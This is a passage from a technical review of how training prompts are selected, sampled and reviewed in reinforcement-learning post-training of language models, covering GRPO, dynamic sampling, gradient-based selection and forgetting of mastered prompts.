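A prompt that follows the average curve exactly scores 1, and a prompt that the model always passes scores 0. Keeping only the prompts that scored above 0.6 reduced a pool of 8,523 mathematics problems to 1,389. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 58.1% on three benchmarks after training on the selected problems, 57.0% after training on the full pool, and 49.4% after training on 1,389 random problems.

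However, the formula measures how close a prompt's rewards are to the average curve, not how well they correlate with it. Suppose the pool's average reward rises from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7 over three epochs. A prompt that climbs from 0 to 0.5 to 1 discriminates strongly but scores 0.78, while a coin-flip prompt that stays at 0.5 scores 0.90. An item-total correlation would be near 1 for the climbing prompt and 0 for the coin flip.

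LIMR also did less well when another group tested it. *LearnAlign* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used it to choose 1,000 problems from a pool of about 17,000. LIMR scored 39.0 against 34.8 for random selection with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 45.9 against 48.1 with a 7-billion-parameter model. Selection took 42.3 GPU-hours, the same as training on the full pool.

LearnAlign compares gradients instead of reward curves. After a short warm-up run, it computes the direction in which each prompt would move the model, scales that direction to unit length, and multiplies it by p(1 − p). A prompt's score is the average dot product of its resulting vector with the vectors of all prompts in the pool. The paper calls p(1 − p) "learnability", which is item information without the discrimination term. The agreement between gradient directions resembles discrimination.

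When trained on 1,000 problems selected by LearnAlign, the smaller model averaged 42.4 and the larger one 54.6, compared with 44.9 and 58.9 when trained on the full pool. Selection and training together took 11.3 GPU-hours on the smaller model, about a quarter of the time for the full pool. Li, Yang and colleagues also trained both models for longer on the selected problems and retested them on three mathematics benchmarks. The smaller model then beat its full-pool scores on all three and the larger model on two, but the smaller model needed 2,000 steps to do so, nearly as many as the 2,174 used for the full pool.

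LIMR and LearnAlign share a weakness with item-total correlation, which shows only whether an item agrees with the other items. If most graders in a pool reward length, a prompt graded on length will agree with the average, and a prompt graded on honesty may look faulty.

### Comparing a prompt with trusted ones

GradAlign compares each prompt with an outside standard instead of the pool's average. The developer supplies a small validation set of trusted problems that represent the intended ability. The program samples the model's answers to these problems and averages their gradients, which gives the direction that would raise the pass rate on the trusted set. It computes a gradient for each candidate prompt in the same way and keeps the prompts whose gradients are closest to that direction. It then trains the model on them and repeats the process with the updated model.

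This is close to measuring discrimination on a chosen ability. Yang and colleagues prove that, with pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the length of a prompt's expected gradient but not its direction. Agreement with the validation gradient therefore shows whether raising the pass rate on a prompt would also raise it on the trusted problems. The gradient of a prompt with negative discrimination would point away from the validation gradient. The measured gradient of a coin-flip prompt is pure noise, and with billions of parameters a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so its agreement with the validation gradient would be close to zero.

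The method uses only the angle between gradients. A version that also used their length did worse with noisy rewards and separated the sound prompts from the coin-flip ones less clearly.

Yang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing prompts in three settings. The first was the experiment with coin-flip rewards on half the prompts. The second used a mixed pool in which the target, a number puzzle called Countdown, made up about 12% of the prompts. The third used problems collected automatically from the web.

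| Prompts chosen by | Coin-flip share after 100 steps | Test score, coin-flip setting | Test score, Countdown | Average test score, web problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 37.2 | 10.4 | 45.0 |
| Pass rate nearest 50% | 87% | 15.2 | 15.2 | 44.3 |
| LearnAlign | 48% | 39.1 | 28.2 | 45.0 |
| GradAlign | 30% | 44.4 | 34.0 | 47.1 |

GradAlign performed best in all three settings, though its lead was only about two points on the web problems, the most realistic of the three. On Countdown, the pass-rate rule nearly stopped selecting the target puzzles because the model rarely solved them at first. By step 50, they made up 1.5% of its selection, compared with 62% for GradAlign.

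Even with GradAlign, the share of coin-flip prompts in the selection rose from 18% at the start of training to 30% after 100 steps. Each candidate's gradient came from only a few rollouts, so some noisy gradients will match the target direction by chance. Sound prompts that the model has mastered give no gradient, so fewer sound prompts remain to be selected ahead of the coin-flip ones.

The comparisons use equal numbers of training steps but not equal computation. Yang and colleagues report that GradAlign's overhead is about 65% of the computation used for training, although their formula gives 52% for the settings they list. On the web problems, extra steps wouldn't have helped random selection catch up, because its accuracy began to fall after step 120.

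The validation set can be small. Ten Countdown puzzles gave a test score of 32.7, almost as good as the 34.0 from a hundred. But the set has to represent what the developer wants, since otherwise the method would select prompts for the wrong target. Its grader matters just as much. In the coin-flip experiment, the rewards on the trusted problems were sound. If the grader had favoured long answers there too, GradAlign would have selected the training prompts whose rewards favour length most consistently.

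## Does oversampling change what the model is trained to do?

Discarding unanimous groups can greatly change the mix of prompts in a training batch, but under GRPO it doesn't change the average direction in which the reward moves the model. Pass-rate filters, and samplers that choose prompts by predicted pass rate, do change that direction, so they train the model on a different objective than randomly drawn prompts would.

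### A batch unlike its pool

Suppose the model almost always passes 60% of the prompts in a pool, passes another 25% of them half the time, and almost never passes the remaining 15%. With groups of eight, dynamic sampling fills the batch as follows.

| Pass rate | Share of pool | Chance of a mixed group | Share of filled batch | Share of GRPO's update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 60% | 14.9% | 26% | 20% |
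| 0.50 | 25% | 99.2% | 71% | 77% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 7.7% | 3% | 3% |

Only 35% of groups are mixed, so the program generates 2.9 times as many rollouts per batch as plain GRPO. In the last column, each mixed group is weighted by σ, on the assumption that the contrast between passes and fails has the same length for every prompt.

The last column is the same for plain GRPO, even though dynamic sampling draws a batch of mostly contested prompts from a pool of mostly mastered ones. In a plain batch of 256 prompts, about 154 have a pass rate of 0.98, and about 131 of those produce unanimous groups that add nothing to the reward update. The mixed groups number about 23, 64 and 3, which is the same 26:71:3 split as with dynamic sampling.

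### Why the average direction stays the same

Plain GRPO averages the updates from all groups, including the zeros from unanimous ones. Dynamic sampling averages only the mixed groups. Leaving out the zeros makes the average larger without changing its direction. If a share q of the groups is mixed, the expected update is 1/q times as large, or 2.9 times in this pool.

The program stops drawing prompts when the batch is full, so the number of draws depends on the results. Okonkwo and colleagues account for this with Wald's identity. If the draws are independent and the decision to stop depends only on draws already made, the expected total contribution equals the expected number of draws times the expected contribution of each draw. The stopping rule therefore doesn't give extra weight to any kind of prompt.

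The argument also applies to Dr. GRPO, because it depends only on unanimous groups contributing nothing. It fails for an algorithm that compares each reward with a fixed reference value, because unanimous groups would then affect training, and dynamic sampling would remove that effect.

### What discarding groups does change

Oversampling makes the updates less noisy. A plain batch of 256 groups from this pool has about 89 useful groups, while a filled batch has 256. If the differences between groups are much larger than the average update, as they usually are, the noise-to-signal ratio falls by about 41%.

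The steps also become longer, by a factor of 2.9 on average with plain gradient ascent and a fixed learning rate. Most language models are trained with Adam or a similar optimizer, which divides each parameter's average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a constant factor of 2.9 cancels out. But noise adds to the typical size of the gradients and not to their average, so the lower noise still makes Adam's average step up to 1.7 times as long in this pool. Part of the advantage of dynamic sampling in comparisons at a fixed learning rate could therefore come from longer steps, which a developer could get with less compute by raising the learning rate.

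Some runs also penalise the model for drifting from its original version. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) subtracts this penalty from every rollout's advantage. The penalty grows with the logarithm of how many times more likely the rollout is under the current model than under the original. In a unanimous group the advantages are zero but the penalty isn't, so discarding the group also discards the penalty.

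For each prompt, oversampling multiplies the drift penalty's strength relative to the reward by the chance of a mixed group. In the example, the penalty keeps 99% of its strength on the contested prompts, 15% on prompts with a pass rate of 0.98, and 8% on those at 0.01. The model can therefore drift more freely, especially on prompts it almost always passes or almost always fails. A developer could avoid this by still computing the penalty on the discarded groups, whose rollouts already exist. Runs with no drift penalty, such as those of Okonkwo and colleagues, don't have this problem.

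Two similar-looking procedures do change the reward objective. The first deletes prompts instead of groups. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes SRPO, a method that removes prompts whose rollouts all pass but keeps those whose rollouts all fail, because a later version of the model may solve them. With groups of eight, a prompt that stayed at a pass rate of 0.9 would have an 18% chance of remaining in the dataset after three rounds of deletion. Its weight in later training would therefore depend on its pass rate.

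The second procedure draws new groups on the same prompt until one is mixed, so every prompt supplies one mixed group. In the example pool, the shares of GRPO's update become 55%, 32% and 14%, compared with 20%, 77% and 3% under both plain GRPO and the usual form of dynamic sampling.

### The objective behind a sampling rule

Suppose the training objective is the sum of F(p) over all prompts, where p is a prompt's pass rate and F is some function. By the chain rule, each prompt contributes F′(p) times the gradient of its pass rate. For GRPO on random prompts with large groups, F(p) is 2 arcsin √p, so F′(p) is 1/√(p(1 − p)).

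Now let a sampler choose prompts with a relative weight w(p) that depends on their current pass rate. The expected contribution of each prompt is multiplied by w(p), so the run follows the function whose slope is

F′(p) = w(p) / √(p(1 − p)).

Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the slope is w(p). Okonkwo and colleagues prove a version of this result for finite groups. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows the same correspondence for weights applied to the advantages. *Reinforce-Ada* multiplies a prompt's sampling weight by its gradient weight to get its total weight. Choosing a prompt twice as often has the same average effect as doubling its advantages.

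The table compares how four objectives divide the total gain across the stages as a prompt's pass rate rises from 0% to 100%.

| Rise in pass rate | Raw pass rate | GRPO, random prompts | GRPO, sampling by 1 − p | GRPO, only prompts at 0.4–0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 10% | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 30% | 23% | 35% | 0% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20% | 13% | 13% | 100% |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 30% | 23% | 11% | 0% |
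| 0.9 to 1 | 10% | 20% | 1% | 0% |

Training with the narrow band in the last column amounts to maximizing the number of prompts that the model passes more than about half the time. This objective doesn't change when a pass rate rises from 0.6 to 1 or falls from 1 to 0.6.

The developers of the reasoning model Kimi 1.5 sampled prompts in proportion to their failure rate, 1 − p. According to Thrampoulidis and colleagues, applying this rule to GRPO gives the objective arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p)). They read the second term, which is largest at a pass rate of one half, as a regulariser that discourages the model from perfecting its training prompts at the expense of other ways to solve problems. They don't prove that this helps on new problems. Even with this term, failing more often never raises the objective, which is highest at a pass rate of 1.

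If a sampler chooses prompts in exact proportion to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the prompt's pass rate, the sampling weight cancels GRPO's division by the same quantity, and the objective is the raw pass rate. This rule favours prompts with pass rates near 0.5 only mildly, since a prompt at 0.1 still gets 60% of the weight of one at 0.5. Sampling in proportion to p(1 − p) favours them more strongly, but the objective is then no longer the raw pass rate.

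Changing which pass rate the sampler favours also changes what the model is trained to do. Okonkwo and colleagues consider pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k for a prompt with pass rate p. They show that GRPO approximately maximises pass@k if the sampler favours prompts with pass rates around 1/(2k), with a suitable spread. That rate is 0.5 for k = 1, 0.25 for k = 2 and 0.125 for k = 4. A developer who targets harder prompts is therefore training the model to succeed at least once in several attempts, which may not suit a product that gives each user one answer.

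A rule that discards groups based on their number of passes also changes the objective, unless it discards only unanimous groups. For example, the Rufus-Air team kept groups with one to twelve passes out of 16. Under GRPO's scaling, that rule hardly affects a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5, but it removes 88% of the weight of a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9.

A filter that runs once before training, by contrast, fixes the set of prompts, and GRPO then trains the model towards a pass rate of 1 on each of them. The training objective leaves out the excluded prompts, but it still increases with every improvement in pass rate on the rest.

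The formula for F′(p) assumes that the sampler uses the current pass rate and that the weight depends only on that rate. If out-of-date estimates make a sampler drift towards easier prompts, the model is trained on an objective that the developers didn't choose. If a rule ranks prompts against each other, the objective also depends on the other prompts in the pool. If the target pass rate changes during the run, the objective changes too.

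### How much the objective matters

Davis and Recht argue that the choice between such functions shouldn't matter if the model is flexible enough and training finds the best possible solution, because every increasing function of the pass rate is largest when the model always passes every prompt. They compare this to choosing between two standard loss functions in classification, neither of which is best for every task. They say the practical effects are hard to guess when there are many prompts and training finds an imperfect solution.

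The narrow band is an exception because its objective is flat above a pass rate of 0.6. A model that passes every prompt 60% of the time scores as well as a perfect one, so even ideal training need not raise the pass rate further.

The other objectives differ when the model has to trade one prompt against another. Suppose an update would raise one pass rate from 0.5 to 0.7 and lower another from 0.99 to 0.8. The sum of raw pass rates would rise by 0.01. GRPO's arcsine objective would fall by 0.32, mostly because it is very steep near a pass rate of 1. The narrow-band objective would rise, because the drop from 0.99 to 0.8 is entirely outside the band.

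Bay and Yearick calculated how far the raw and arcsine objectives differ on Big-Math's mix of difficulties. In the large-group limit, prompts with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 receive 13.9% of the total gradient under the raw objective and 24.7% under the arcsine one. For prompts with pass rates between 0.4 and 0.6, the shares are 22.8% and 17.5%. A filter that kept only these middle prompts would reduce the extreme prompts' share to zero, a bigger change than switching between GRPO and Dr. GRPO. GRPO and Dr. GRPO differ much less with groups of eight than in the large-group limit, because so many extreme prompts give unanimous groups.

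Bay and Yearick's simulation also shows how the objective can affect the path of training without changing its end point. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest had an average pass rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. Dynamic sampling was fastest, as expected from its longer steps, but needed 3.5 times as many draws. Each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so improving on one could never hurt another. That may happen in a language model, where prompts share parameters.

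Evidence from language models suggests that moderate changes to the objective have small effects. Thrampoulidis and colleagues cite a study in which an algorithm without GRPO's divisor did about as well as GRPO. Okonkwo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in three ways, with their sampler's target pass rate fixed at 0.5, fixed at 0.29, or moving gradually towards harder prompts. The average scores were 46.3, 46.1 and 46.9, respectively. The model with the moving target also solved 69.6% of problems within 16 attempts, compared with 66.3% for a plain GRPO model.

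*Curate the Learning Signal for Reinforcement Learning*, a research note related to Reinforce-Ada, compares two versions of the algorithm that gave hard prompts the same extra weight, in line with maximising log p. One kept sampling until each prompt had a mixed group, with both passes and fails, while the other only gave more rollouts to prompts with low estimated pass rates. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, the first scored 62.3%, the second 60.9%, and plain GRPO 61.1%. Changing the objective without guaranteeing mixed groups brought no gain, though differences this small could be noise.

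According to the note, extra rollouts don't have to change the objective. If the program averages the rollouts within each prompt before combining prompts, a larger group makes that prompt's contribution less noisy without increasing its weight. If the program instead sums over all rollouts, prompts with more rollouts get more weight. Under GRPO, a larger group also slightly raises the weight of very easy and very hard prompts, because their rollouts are less likely to all get the same reward.

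### Topics and skills

Pass rates usually differ between subjects, so a rule based only on pass rates can also change the mix of subjects. Suppose half of a pool is arithmetic problems that the model passes 50% of the time, and the other half is formatting tasks that it passes 98% of the time. With groups of eight, arithmetic makes up 87% of the mixed groups and about 90% of GRPO's update, so the run trains the model mostly on arithmetic even though the pool is evenly split.

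Ramesh and colleagues studied this problem by training models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on several kinds of reasoning task at once. In one three-task setting, training with plain GRPO brought quick improvement on Countdown number puzzles but lagged on ARC (finding the rule behind a pattern) and Zebra logic puzzles. The tasks also differed in how often their groups were unanimous. They point out that drawing more prompts from a weak task may therefore do little, because the program discards many of the extra groups as unanimous.

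The method, MT-GRPO, has two parts. The first raises the weight of tasks with low rewards or little recent improvement. It measures performance by rewards rather than GRPO's loss, because the loss can be zero whether the model fails or passes every attempt. An earlier version that based the weights only on the worst task kept putting nearly all the weight on a single task and almost stopped training on Countdown. The second part is a sampler that accounts for how often each task's groups are discarded, so that the tasks' shares of the final batch match the chosen weights.

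MT-GRPO's accuracy on the worst task was 16 to 28 percentage points higher than plain GRPO's and 6 points higher than DAPO's, with similar average accuracy. MT-GRPO both changes the task weights and enforces the batch shares, so this comparison doesn't show how much each one helps.

The same figures imply that DAPO did better than plain GRPO on the worst task. The opposite would be more likely if discarding unanimous groups further reduced the training signal from weak tasks. DAPO includes other changes besides dynamic sampling, but its lead fits the argument that plain GRPO already has the imbalance and that dynamic sampling moves the model faster in the same direction. The imbalance becomes a new distortion when a developer sets task weights and expects the updates to follow them.

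Filters that select prompts near a target pass rate can cause a larger shift. In Yang and colleagues' mixed pool, choosing the prompts with pass rates nearest 50% removed nearly all the Countdown puzzles that the model was supposed to learn.

### Remedies from adaptive testing

Adaptive tests have a similar problem. Zhuang and colleagues explain in their survey that choosing questions by how much information they provide favours the most discriminating ones. Some questions are then used far too often and others hardly at all, and the selected questions may not cover the subject evenly. Test makers have developed several controls, some of which suit model training better than others.

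Exposure limits prevent a test from using a few questions too often. In the Sympson–Hetter method, the computer selects a question by the usual rule but gives it to the examinee only with a set probability. If the rule would select a question for half of all examinees and the limit is 20%, the computer gives it in 40% of those cases and otherwise moves on to another. Zhuang and colleagues note that the method may do little to increase the use of rarely used questions.

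Test makers need these limits because examinees can learn popular questions in advance. In reinforcement learning, the same model trains on the same prompts repeatedly, so it can memorise them. With a pool of 17,000 prompts and batches of 256, plain GRPO draws each prompt about once every 66 updates. If the pool had the mix of pass rates in the first example, dynamic sampling would draw each prompt about once every 23 updates. A filter that kept only the contested quarter would train on each of those prompts about once every 17 updates. A cap on repeats is therefore useful in training too, though it can't bring back prompts that the selection rule never chooses.

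Content quotas carry over most directly. Zhuang and colleagues describe a method for building question banks that maximises information while keeping the required mix of content. A training program can similarly fix each subject's share of the mixed groups and choose by pass rate only within subjects, much as the sampler in MT-GRPO does. In the arithmetic and formatting example, splitting the mixed groups equally would raise formatting's share of the GRPO update from about 10% to 42%. But the program would have to generate 3.9 groups of rollouts for every one it keeps, compared with 1.8 without the quota, and most of the extra rollouts would be on formatting tasks that the model already passes. Quotas also depend on how prompts are labelled. If a developer sorts them into "mathematics" and "coding", the quota can't protect a skill used in both, such as admitting uncertainty.

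A-stratified selection, which saves highly discriminating questions until the ability estimate is more precise, is harder to justify in training than in a test. An examinee's ability stays the same during a test, so these questions are just as useful later. A model's ability is supposed to rise during training, and its pass rate on a highly discriminating prompt goes from low to high over a short stretch of improvement. If the developer holds that prompt back, the model may already pass it on every attempt by the time the developer uses it.

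Rough estimates are still a problem for samplers that predict pass rates. When a prompt's pass rate is near 50%, the same error in estimated ability makes the predicted pass rate less accurate if the prompt is steep. This is a reason to measure steep prompts more often, but not to postpone them.

Test designers can also stratify questions by difficulty. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* compares ways to shorten a 519-question test of an AI agent. One method sorts the questions by difficulty, divides them into equal bands, takes the middle question from each band and weights it by the band's share of the full test. With 100 questions, its best version missed the full test's pass rate by an average of 2.65 percentage points, compared with 2.94 for random selection and 2.92 for adaptive testing with Rasch curves. Adaptive testing that models several abilities was more accurate, at 1.97,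 but the developers chose the difficulty bands because they were simpler to operate.

A run can sample contested prompts more often without changing its original objective if it divides each prompt's update by the relative rate at which the sampler chose it. With this weighting, a prompt chosen three times as often as it would be at random counts for a third as much each time. Very large weights on rarely chosen prompts would make the updates noisy, so developers may prefer to correct only part of the difference. Weighting cannot restore the contribution of a prompt that the sampler never chooses, or of one whose groups are always unanimous.

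## What happens to prompts the model almost always passes?

As a model masters a prompt, the prompt's groups contain fewer failures, and GRPO trains on it less. This saves compute if the model has nothing more to learn from the prompt, but it is a problem if the model still fails occasionally or if training on other prompts is making it fail again.

### What an all-pass group leaves open

When all eight answers in a group pass, the reward adds nothing to the update. This is true whether the prompt's pass rate is very close to 1 and will stay there, is steady at 0.97, or was 0.999 a hundred updates ago and is now falling.

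| Pass rate | Groups of eight with a failure | Rollouts per mixed group | Failures per million answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 83% | 10 | 200,000 |
| 0.97 | 22% | 37 | 30,000 |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 104 | 10,000 |
| 0.999 | 0.8% | 1,004 | 1,000 |

A developer needs about 300 passes in a row to be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1%.

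This ambiguity also affects research on forgetting. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) retried prompts that a model had earlier passed on every attempt. Of 1,275 retries, 269 (21%) contained at least one failure, which they interpret as partial regression. But they sampled eight answers per prompt by default, and at that sample size a prompt with a constant pass rate of 0.97 would have at least one failure in 22% of retries. The 21% could therefore come from rare failures that, by chance, didn't occur in the earlier attempts.

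### How quickly rare failures disappear

Suppose a prompt follows Rasch's curve and has a small failure rate e. A group of G answers then rarely contains more than one failure. It contains exactly one with a probability of about Ge, and σ for such a group is √(G − 1)/G. Averaged over all groups, σ is about

Ge × √(G − 1)/G = e√(G − 1),

or 2.65e for groups of eight. Okonkwo and colleagues prove an equivalent result, that the average never exceeds this value and approaches it as e shrinks.

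In the Rasch model, each update raises ability by the learning rate η times this average. Near the top of the curve, e is approximately e^(−(θ − b)), so a small rise in ability θ cuts the failure rate by the same fraction. Each update therefore lowers the failure rate by about η√(G − 1) times its square. Starting from a failure rate e₀, after t updates

1/e = 1/e₀ + η√(G − 1) × t.

The failure rate eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of updates, and so to the number of rollouts. Going from 1% to 0.1% takes about ten times as many rollouts as going from 10% to 1%. Each failure in a group still cuts the failure rate by about the same fraction, but failures become rarer. Discrimination (a) scales both the update and the effect of ability on the failure rate, so a prompt with a = 2 improves four times as fast as one with a = 1.

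With very large groups, the update shrinks only with √e, and the same calculation gives the faster 1/t² decline in Rad and colleagues' model. The calculation also assumes plain gradient ascent. Adam enlarges small gradients, which would speed up progress if every prompt in the pool were nearly mastered. In a mixed pool, the contested prompts determine how much Adam scales the gradients, so it does little to enlarge those from rare failures.

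Dynamic sampling doesn't remove the limit. If each prompt in a pool has a 1% failure rate, the program generates about 13 groups for each one it keeps. At 0.1%, it generates about 125. Every update is then full-sized and cuts the failure rate by a constant fraction, so the model improves much faster per update. But each update needs more rollouts as failures become rarer, so the failure rate still falls in inverse proportion to the total number of rollouts.

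In a mixed pool, contested prompts make up most of the batch. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 0.5 and the other half have a pass rate of 0.999, a filled batch of 256 groups contains about two from the nearly mastered half. Even if nearly mastered prompts are 90% of the pool, they make up only 7% of the batch.

Stricter filters can exclude rare failures almost entirely. The Rufus-Air cut-off discards every group of 16 with one to three failures. It would keep about one in 900 groups from a prompt with a pass rate of 0.97, whereas plain dynamic sampling would keep 39%.

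### Do solved prompts stay solved?

*C-GRPO* (2026) introduces a method that uses less compute on easy prompts, and argues that this is harmless for three reasons. An all-pass group produces no update, so the model can't be pushed away from correct behaviour on that prompt. A drift penalty keeps the model close to its reference version. If accuracy did fall, the next recalibration would give the prompt a larger budget again.

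The first reason is incomplete because updates from other prompts change the same parameters. *MCPO* (2026) reports that a model's outputs on mastered prompts can change substantially even though those prompts contribute no learning signal. The penalty is only a partial safeguard because it pulls the model towards the reference model, so it can't preserve a skill learned later. Discarding a group before computing its gradient may also discard its share of the penalty. Recalibration is the most convincing of the three reasons if it happens often enough and uses enough answers to detect a small decline.

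A better argument for neglecting solved prompts comes from test theory. If all prompts depend on one ability, training on contested prompts also reduces failures on easy ones. With groups of eight rollouts, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 raises ability about 175 times as much per group as an equally discriminating prompt with a pass rate of 0.999. One additional unit of ability would cut a prompt's failure rate from 3% to 1.1% without any training on that prompt, so a developer would have no reason to use rollouts on it.

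Okonkwo and colleagues found that pass-rate estimates became outdated, and that prompts had often become easier between visits, which gives this argument some support. But their result describes typical prompts, and the model can still get worse at a few while improving on most, especially if its failures on those few depend on something it doesn't learn from the contested prompts.

Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, measure the two effects separately. For each test prompt, they record the best pass rate the model has reached so far. The attained gain is the rise from the starting pass rate to that best, and the unrecovered loss is the fall from that best to the current pass rate. The average improvement is the average attained gain minus the average unrecovered loss.

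Training Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems drawn at random from a fixed set produced an attained gain of 28.2 points and an unrecovered loss of 17.5 points. By the end, the model had lost more than half of what it had gained at some point. Only 6.5% of the prompts improved without a detectable decline during training.

To find the cause of forgetting, Shen and colleagues saved passing answers from several reinforcement-learning runs. They then used ordinary supervised training to train one model on the answers in their original order and another on the same answers shuffled. The original order caused more unrecovered loss in all six comparisons, by 1.8 to 8.1 points, and lower final accuracy in four. The changing mix of prompts and answers can therefore cause forgetting by itself. But they saw similar forgetting when they kept the answers from all-pass groups, so the missing signal from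 solved prompts isn't the only cause.

Forgetting also occurs when prompts stay in the pool. Zhou and colleagues tracked individual mathematics problems and found that rewards fell on some of them, even though the run returned to every problem 20 times. They count a problem as forgotten only if its average reward drops by more than 0.05, so a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 5% wouldn't count.

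The model seems most likely to lose skills it has only recently learned. Shen and colleagues found especially large losses on prompts with low initial pass rates. Qin and colleagues looked at 292 validation problems that their starting model solved in some attempts but no more than half. After GRPO, the model failed all 64 attempts on 11.0% of these problems. When training also included review of mastered prompts, it failed all 64 on 6.8%.

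There is less evidence that adaptive selection makes forgetting worse. In *Curriculum Learning for Countdown Reasoning in RL Fine-Tuning*, a Stanford student project, Fengzhou Li trained a half-billion-parameter model on number puzzles. A run that favoured puzzles with pass rates near 50% ended with 54.9% accuracy on the easier, three-number puzzles, compared with 74.2% for random selection.

Li attributes the gap to forgetting, but other explanations are possible. The adaptive run may never have learned the easy puzzles as well as the other run did, since it also did worse on the harder puzzles, 24.8% against 33.4%, and Li reports only its final accuracy. The sampler gave untried puzzles at least 13 times the weight of any puzzle already tried, so puzzle selection was close to random early in training. The experiment used one run per method and 50 test puzzles.

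### Letting a prompt return

Some filters exclude a prompt permanently, while others let it return later. The table shows what several rules do to a prompt with a pass rate of 0.97.

| Rule | Effect at a pass rate of 0.97 | Can the prompt return? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete before training if four answers out of four pass | 89% chance of deletion | No |
| Delete during training after an all-pass group of eight | 78% chance of deletion per visit, 99% within three visits | No |
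| Dynamic sampling | Discards 78% of its groups | Yes, at the next random draw |
| Favour contested prompts, with a minimum weight for the rest | Draws it rarely | Yes, but slowly |
| Review queue | Retries it after an all-pass group | Yes, often within the same pass through the data |

Permanently deleting a prompt is reasonable only if the developer expects the model to keep solving it by practicing the same skills on other prompts, or tests deleted prompts separately. Even then, one group of responses that all pass is weak grounds for deletion.

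A sampling floor gives every prompt a minimum weight. Zhou and colleagues' method, TrajVal, raises each prompt's score to the power 0.3 and replaces any result below 0.05 with 0.05. It draws a prompt at the floor about a thirteenth as often as one with a score of 0.25. GRESO, another method in their experiments, may skip prompts whose responses all passed or all failed in each recent group, but it keeps the probability of skipping between 5% and 95%, so it never excludes a prompt for good.

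A sampler with a low floor can still draw solved prompts too rarely to catch a decline quickly. In the earlier example of a 17,000-prompt pool, random selection draws each prompt about once every 66 updates. If a solved prompt's pass rate slips to 0.8, its next mixed group comes after about 80 updates on average. With a sampler that draws solved prompts at a sixth of the average rate, that would take about 480 updates, which is longer than many of the training runs described here. Li's sampler also had a floor, which gave a solved puzzle a sixth of the weight of one the model solved half the time.

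Qin and colleagues' method, ReMind, instead schedules when these prompts return to training. When all answers to a prompt pass, the prompt has a 25% chance of entering a queue. Every fifth update, ReMind fills up to a tenth of the batch with prompts from the front of the queue, and the model generates new answers to them. A prompt leaves the queue if all its new answers pass; otherwise it goes to the back. These repeated prompts make up about 2% of all prompts, and the total number of rollouts stays the same.

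Adding ReMind to plain GRPO raised the average score on eight image-and-text benchmarks from 60.3 to 64.1, and adding it to DAPO raised the average from 61.0 to 64.5. Three further runs of ReMind with GRPO averaged 64.2, though Qin and colleagues didn't repeat the GRPO baseline. These gains are large given how few reviews affect the update. If 21% of reviews produce a mixed group, those reviews make up only about 0.4% of all groups.

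The gains may not come from protecting solved prompts. Reviewing randomly chosen prompts that the model had already seen, solved or not, scored 62.9 with the same budget, an improvement about 70% as large as ReMind's. Reviewing randomly chosen solved prompts scored slightly lower, at 62.4.

Qin and colleagues also tested whether the timing of reviews matters. Starting from one checkpoint, they reviewed the same solved prompts either immediately or after a delay of 5 to 40 updates. The longer the delay, the further the delayed group fell behind the immediate group in the share of prompts the model passed 16 times out of 16. The gap could have grown because the model got worse on the prompts that were waiting, but also because it got better on the reviewed ones by training on them.

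Prompts that left the queue mostly stayed solved. At a later check, 11.5% of them failed at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 15.3% of the same prompts under plain GRPO. If all the prompts in a run had the same pass rate, that rate would be 99.2% with the queue and 99.0% under plain GRPO.

### Replaying old answers

Reviewing a prompt requires new rollouts, and the model learns nothing from them if they all pass. Shen and colleagues instead save passing answers during training and keep training the model to reproduce them. At each update, the program samples some saved answers and adds a supervised-learning term for them, with a tenth of the weight of the reinforcement-learning term. The program favours prompts whose last measured pass rate was low, and temporarily lowers a prompt's priority after replaying it.

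On Qwen3-8B-Base, replay cut the unrecovered loss on mathematics from 17.5 points to 4.5. The attained gain also fell, from 28.2 points to 22.1, but final accuracy was higher with replay, at 41.3% compared with 34.4% without it. Across eight combinations of model and task, replay reduced the loss in seven. It also improved final accuracy in seven, though by less than half a point in two of them. The chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts rose in all eight. The runs with and without replay had the same number of updates. Replay adds some computation to each update but no rollouts.

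Replay helped most on puzzles in which letters stand for digits in a sum, where accuracy was 58.6% with replay and 31.8% without. A loss of variety in the model's answers explains the poor result without replay better than forgetting, the explanation Shen and colleagues give. The unrecovered loss on the test puzzles was only 0.2 points. Without replay, the model solved 31.8% of the puzzles whether it had one attempt or 64, so its answers to a given puzzle nearly always either all passed or all failed, which gave GRPO almost nothing to learn from.

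Other methods protect old behaviour without storing answers. *MCPO* penalises the model if its output probabilities on a mastered prompt change by more than a set amount from one update to the next. In Qin and colleagues' comparison, MCPO scored 61.3, one point above GRPO. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained a very small model on four tasks in turn, such as adding and sorting digits. Mixing in examples generated by the model stopped it from forgetting the earlier tasks. A model can therefore learn something new without losing old skills if the training objective still includes them, though model size and learning rate also affect the outcome.

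Extra training on solved prompts also has drawbacks. GRPO normally limits overfitting because a prompt that always passes stops affecting the update. Replay removes that limit and rewards the model for repeating particular texts, including any that a faulty grader approved. Qin and colleagues' method keeps the limit because it generates new answers, but they still advise watching for overfitting when the training data are narrow. They also found that the average score fell as review increased, from 64.1 with 2% of prompts devoted to review to 63.2 with 4% and 62.8 with 10%, perhaps because reviews displaced new prompts.

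### Learning from all-pass groups

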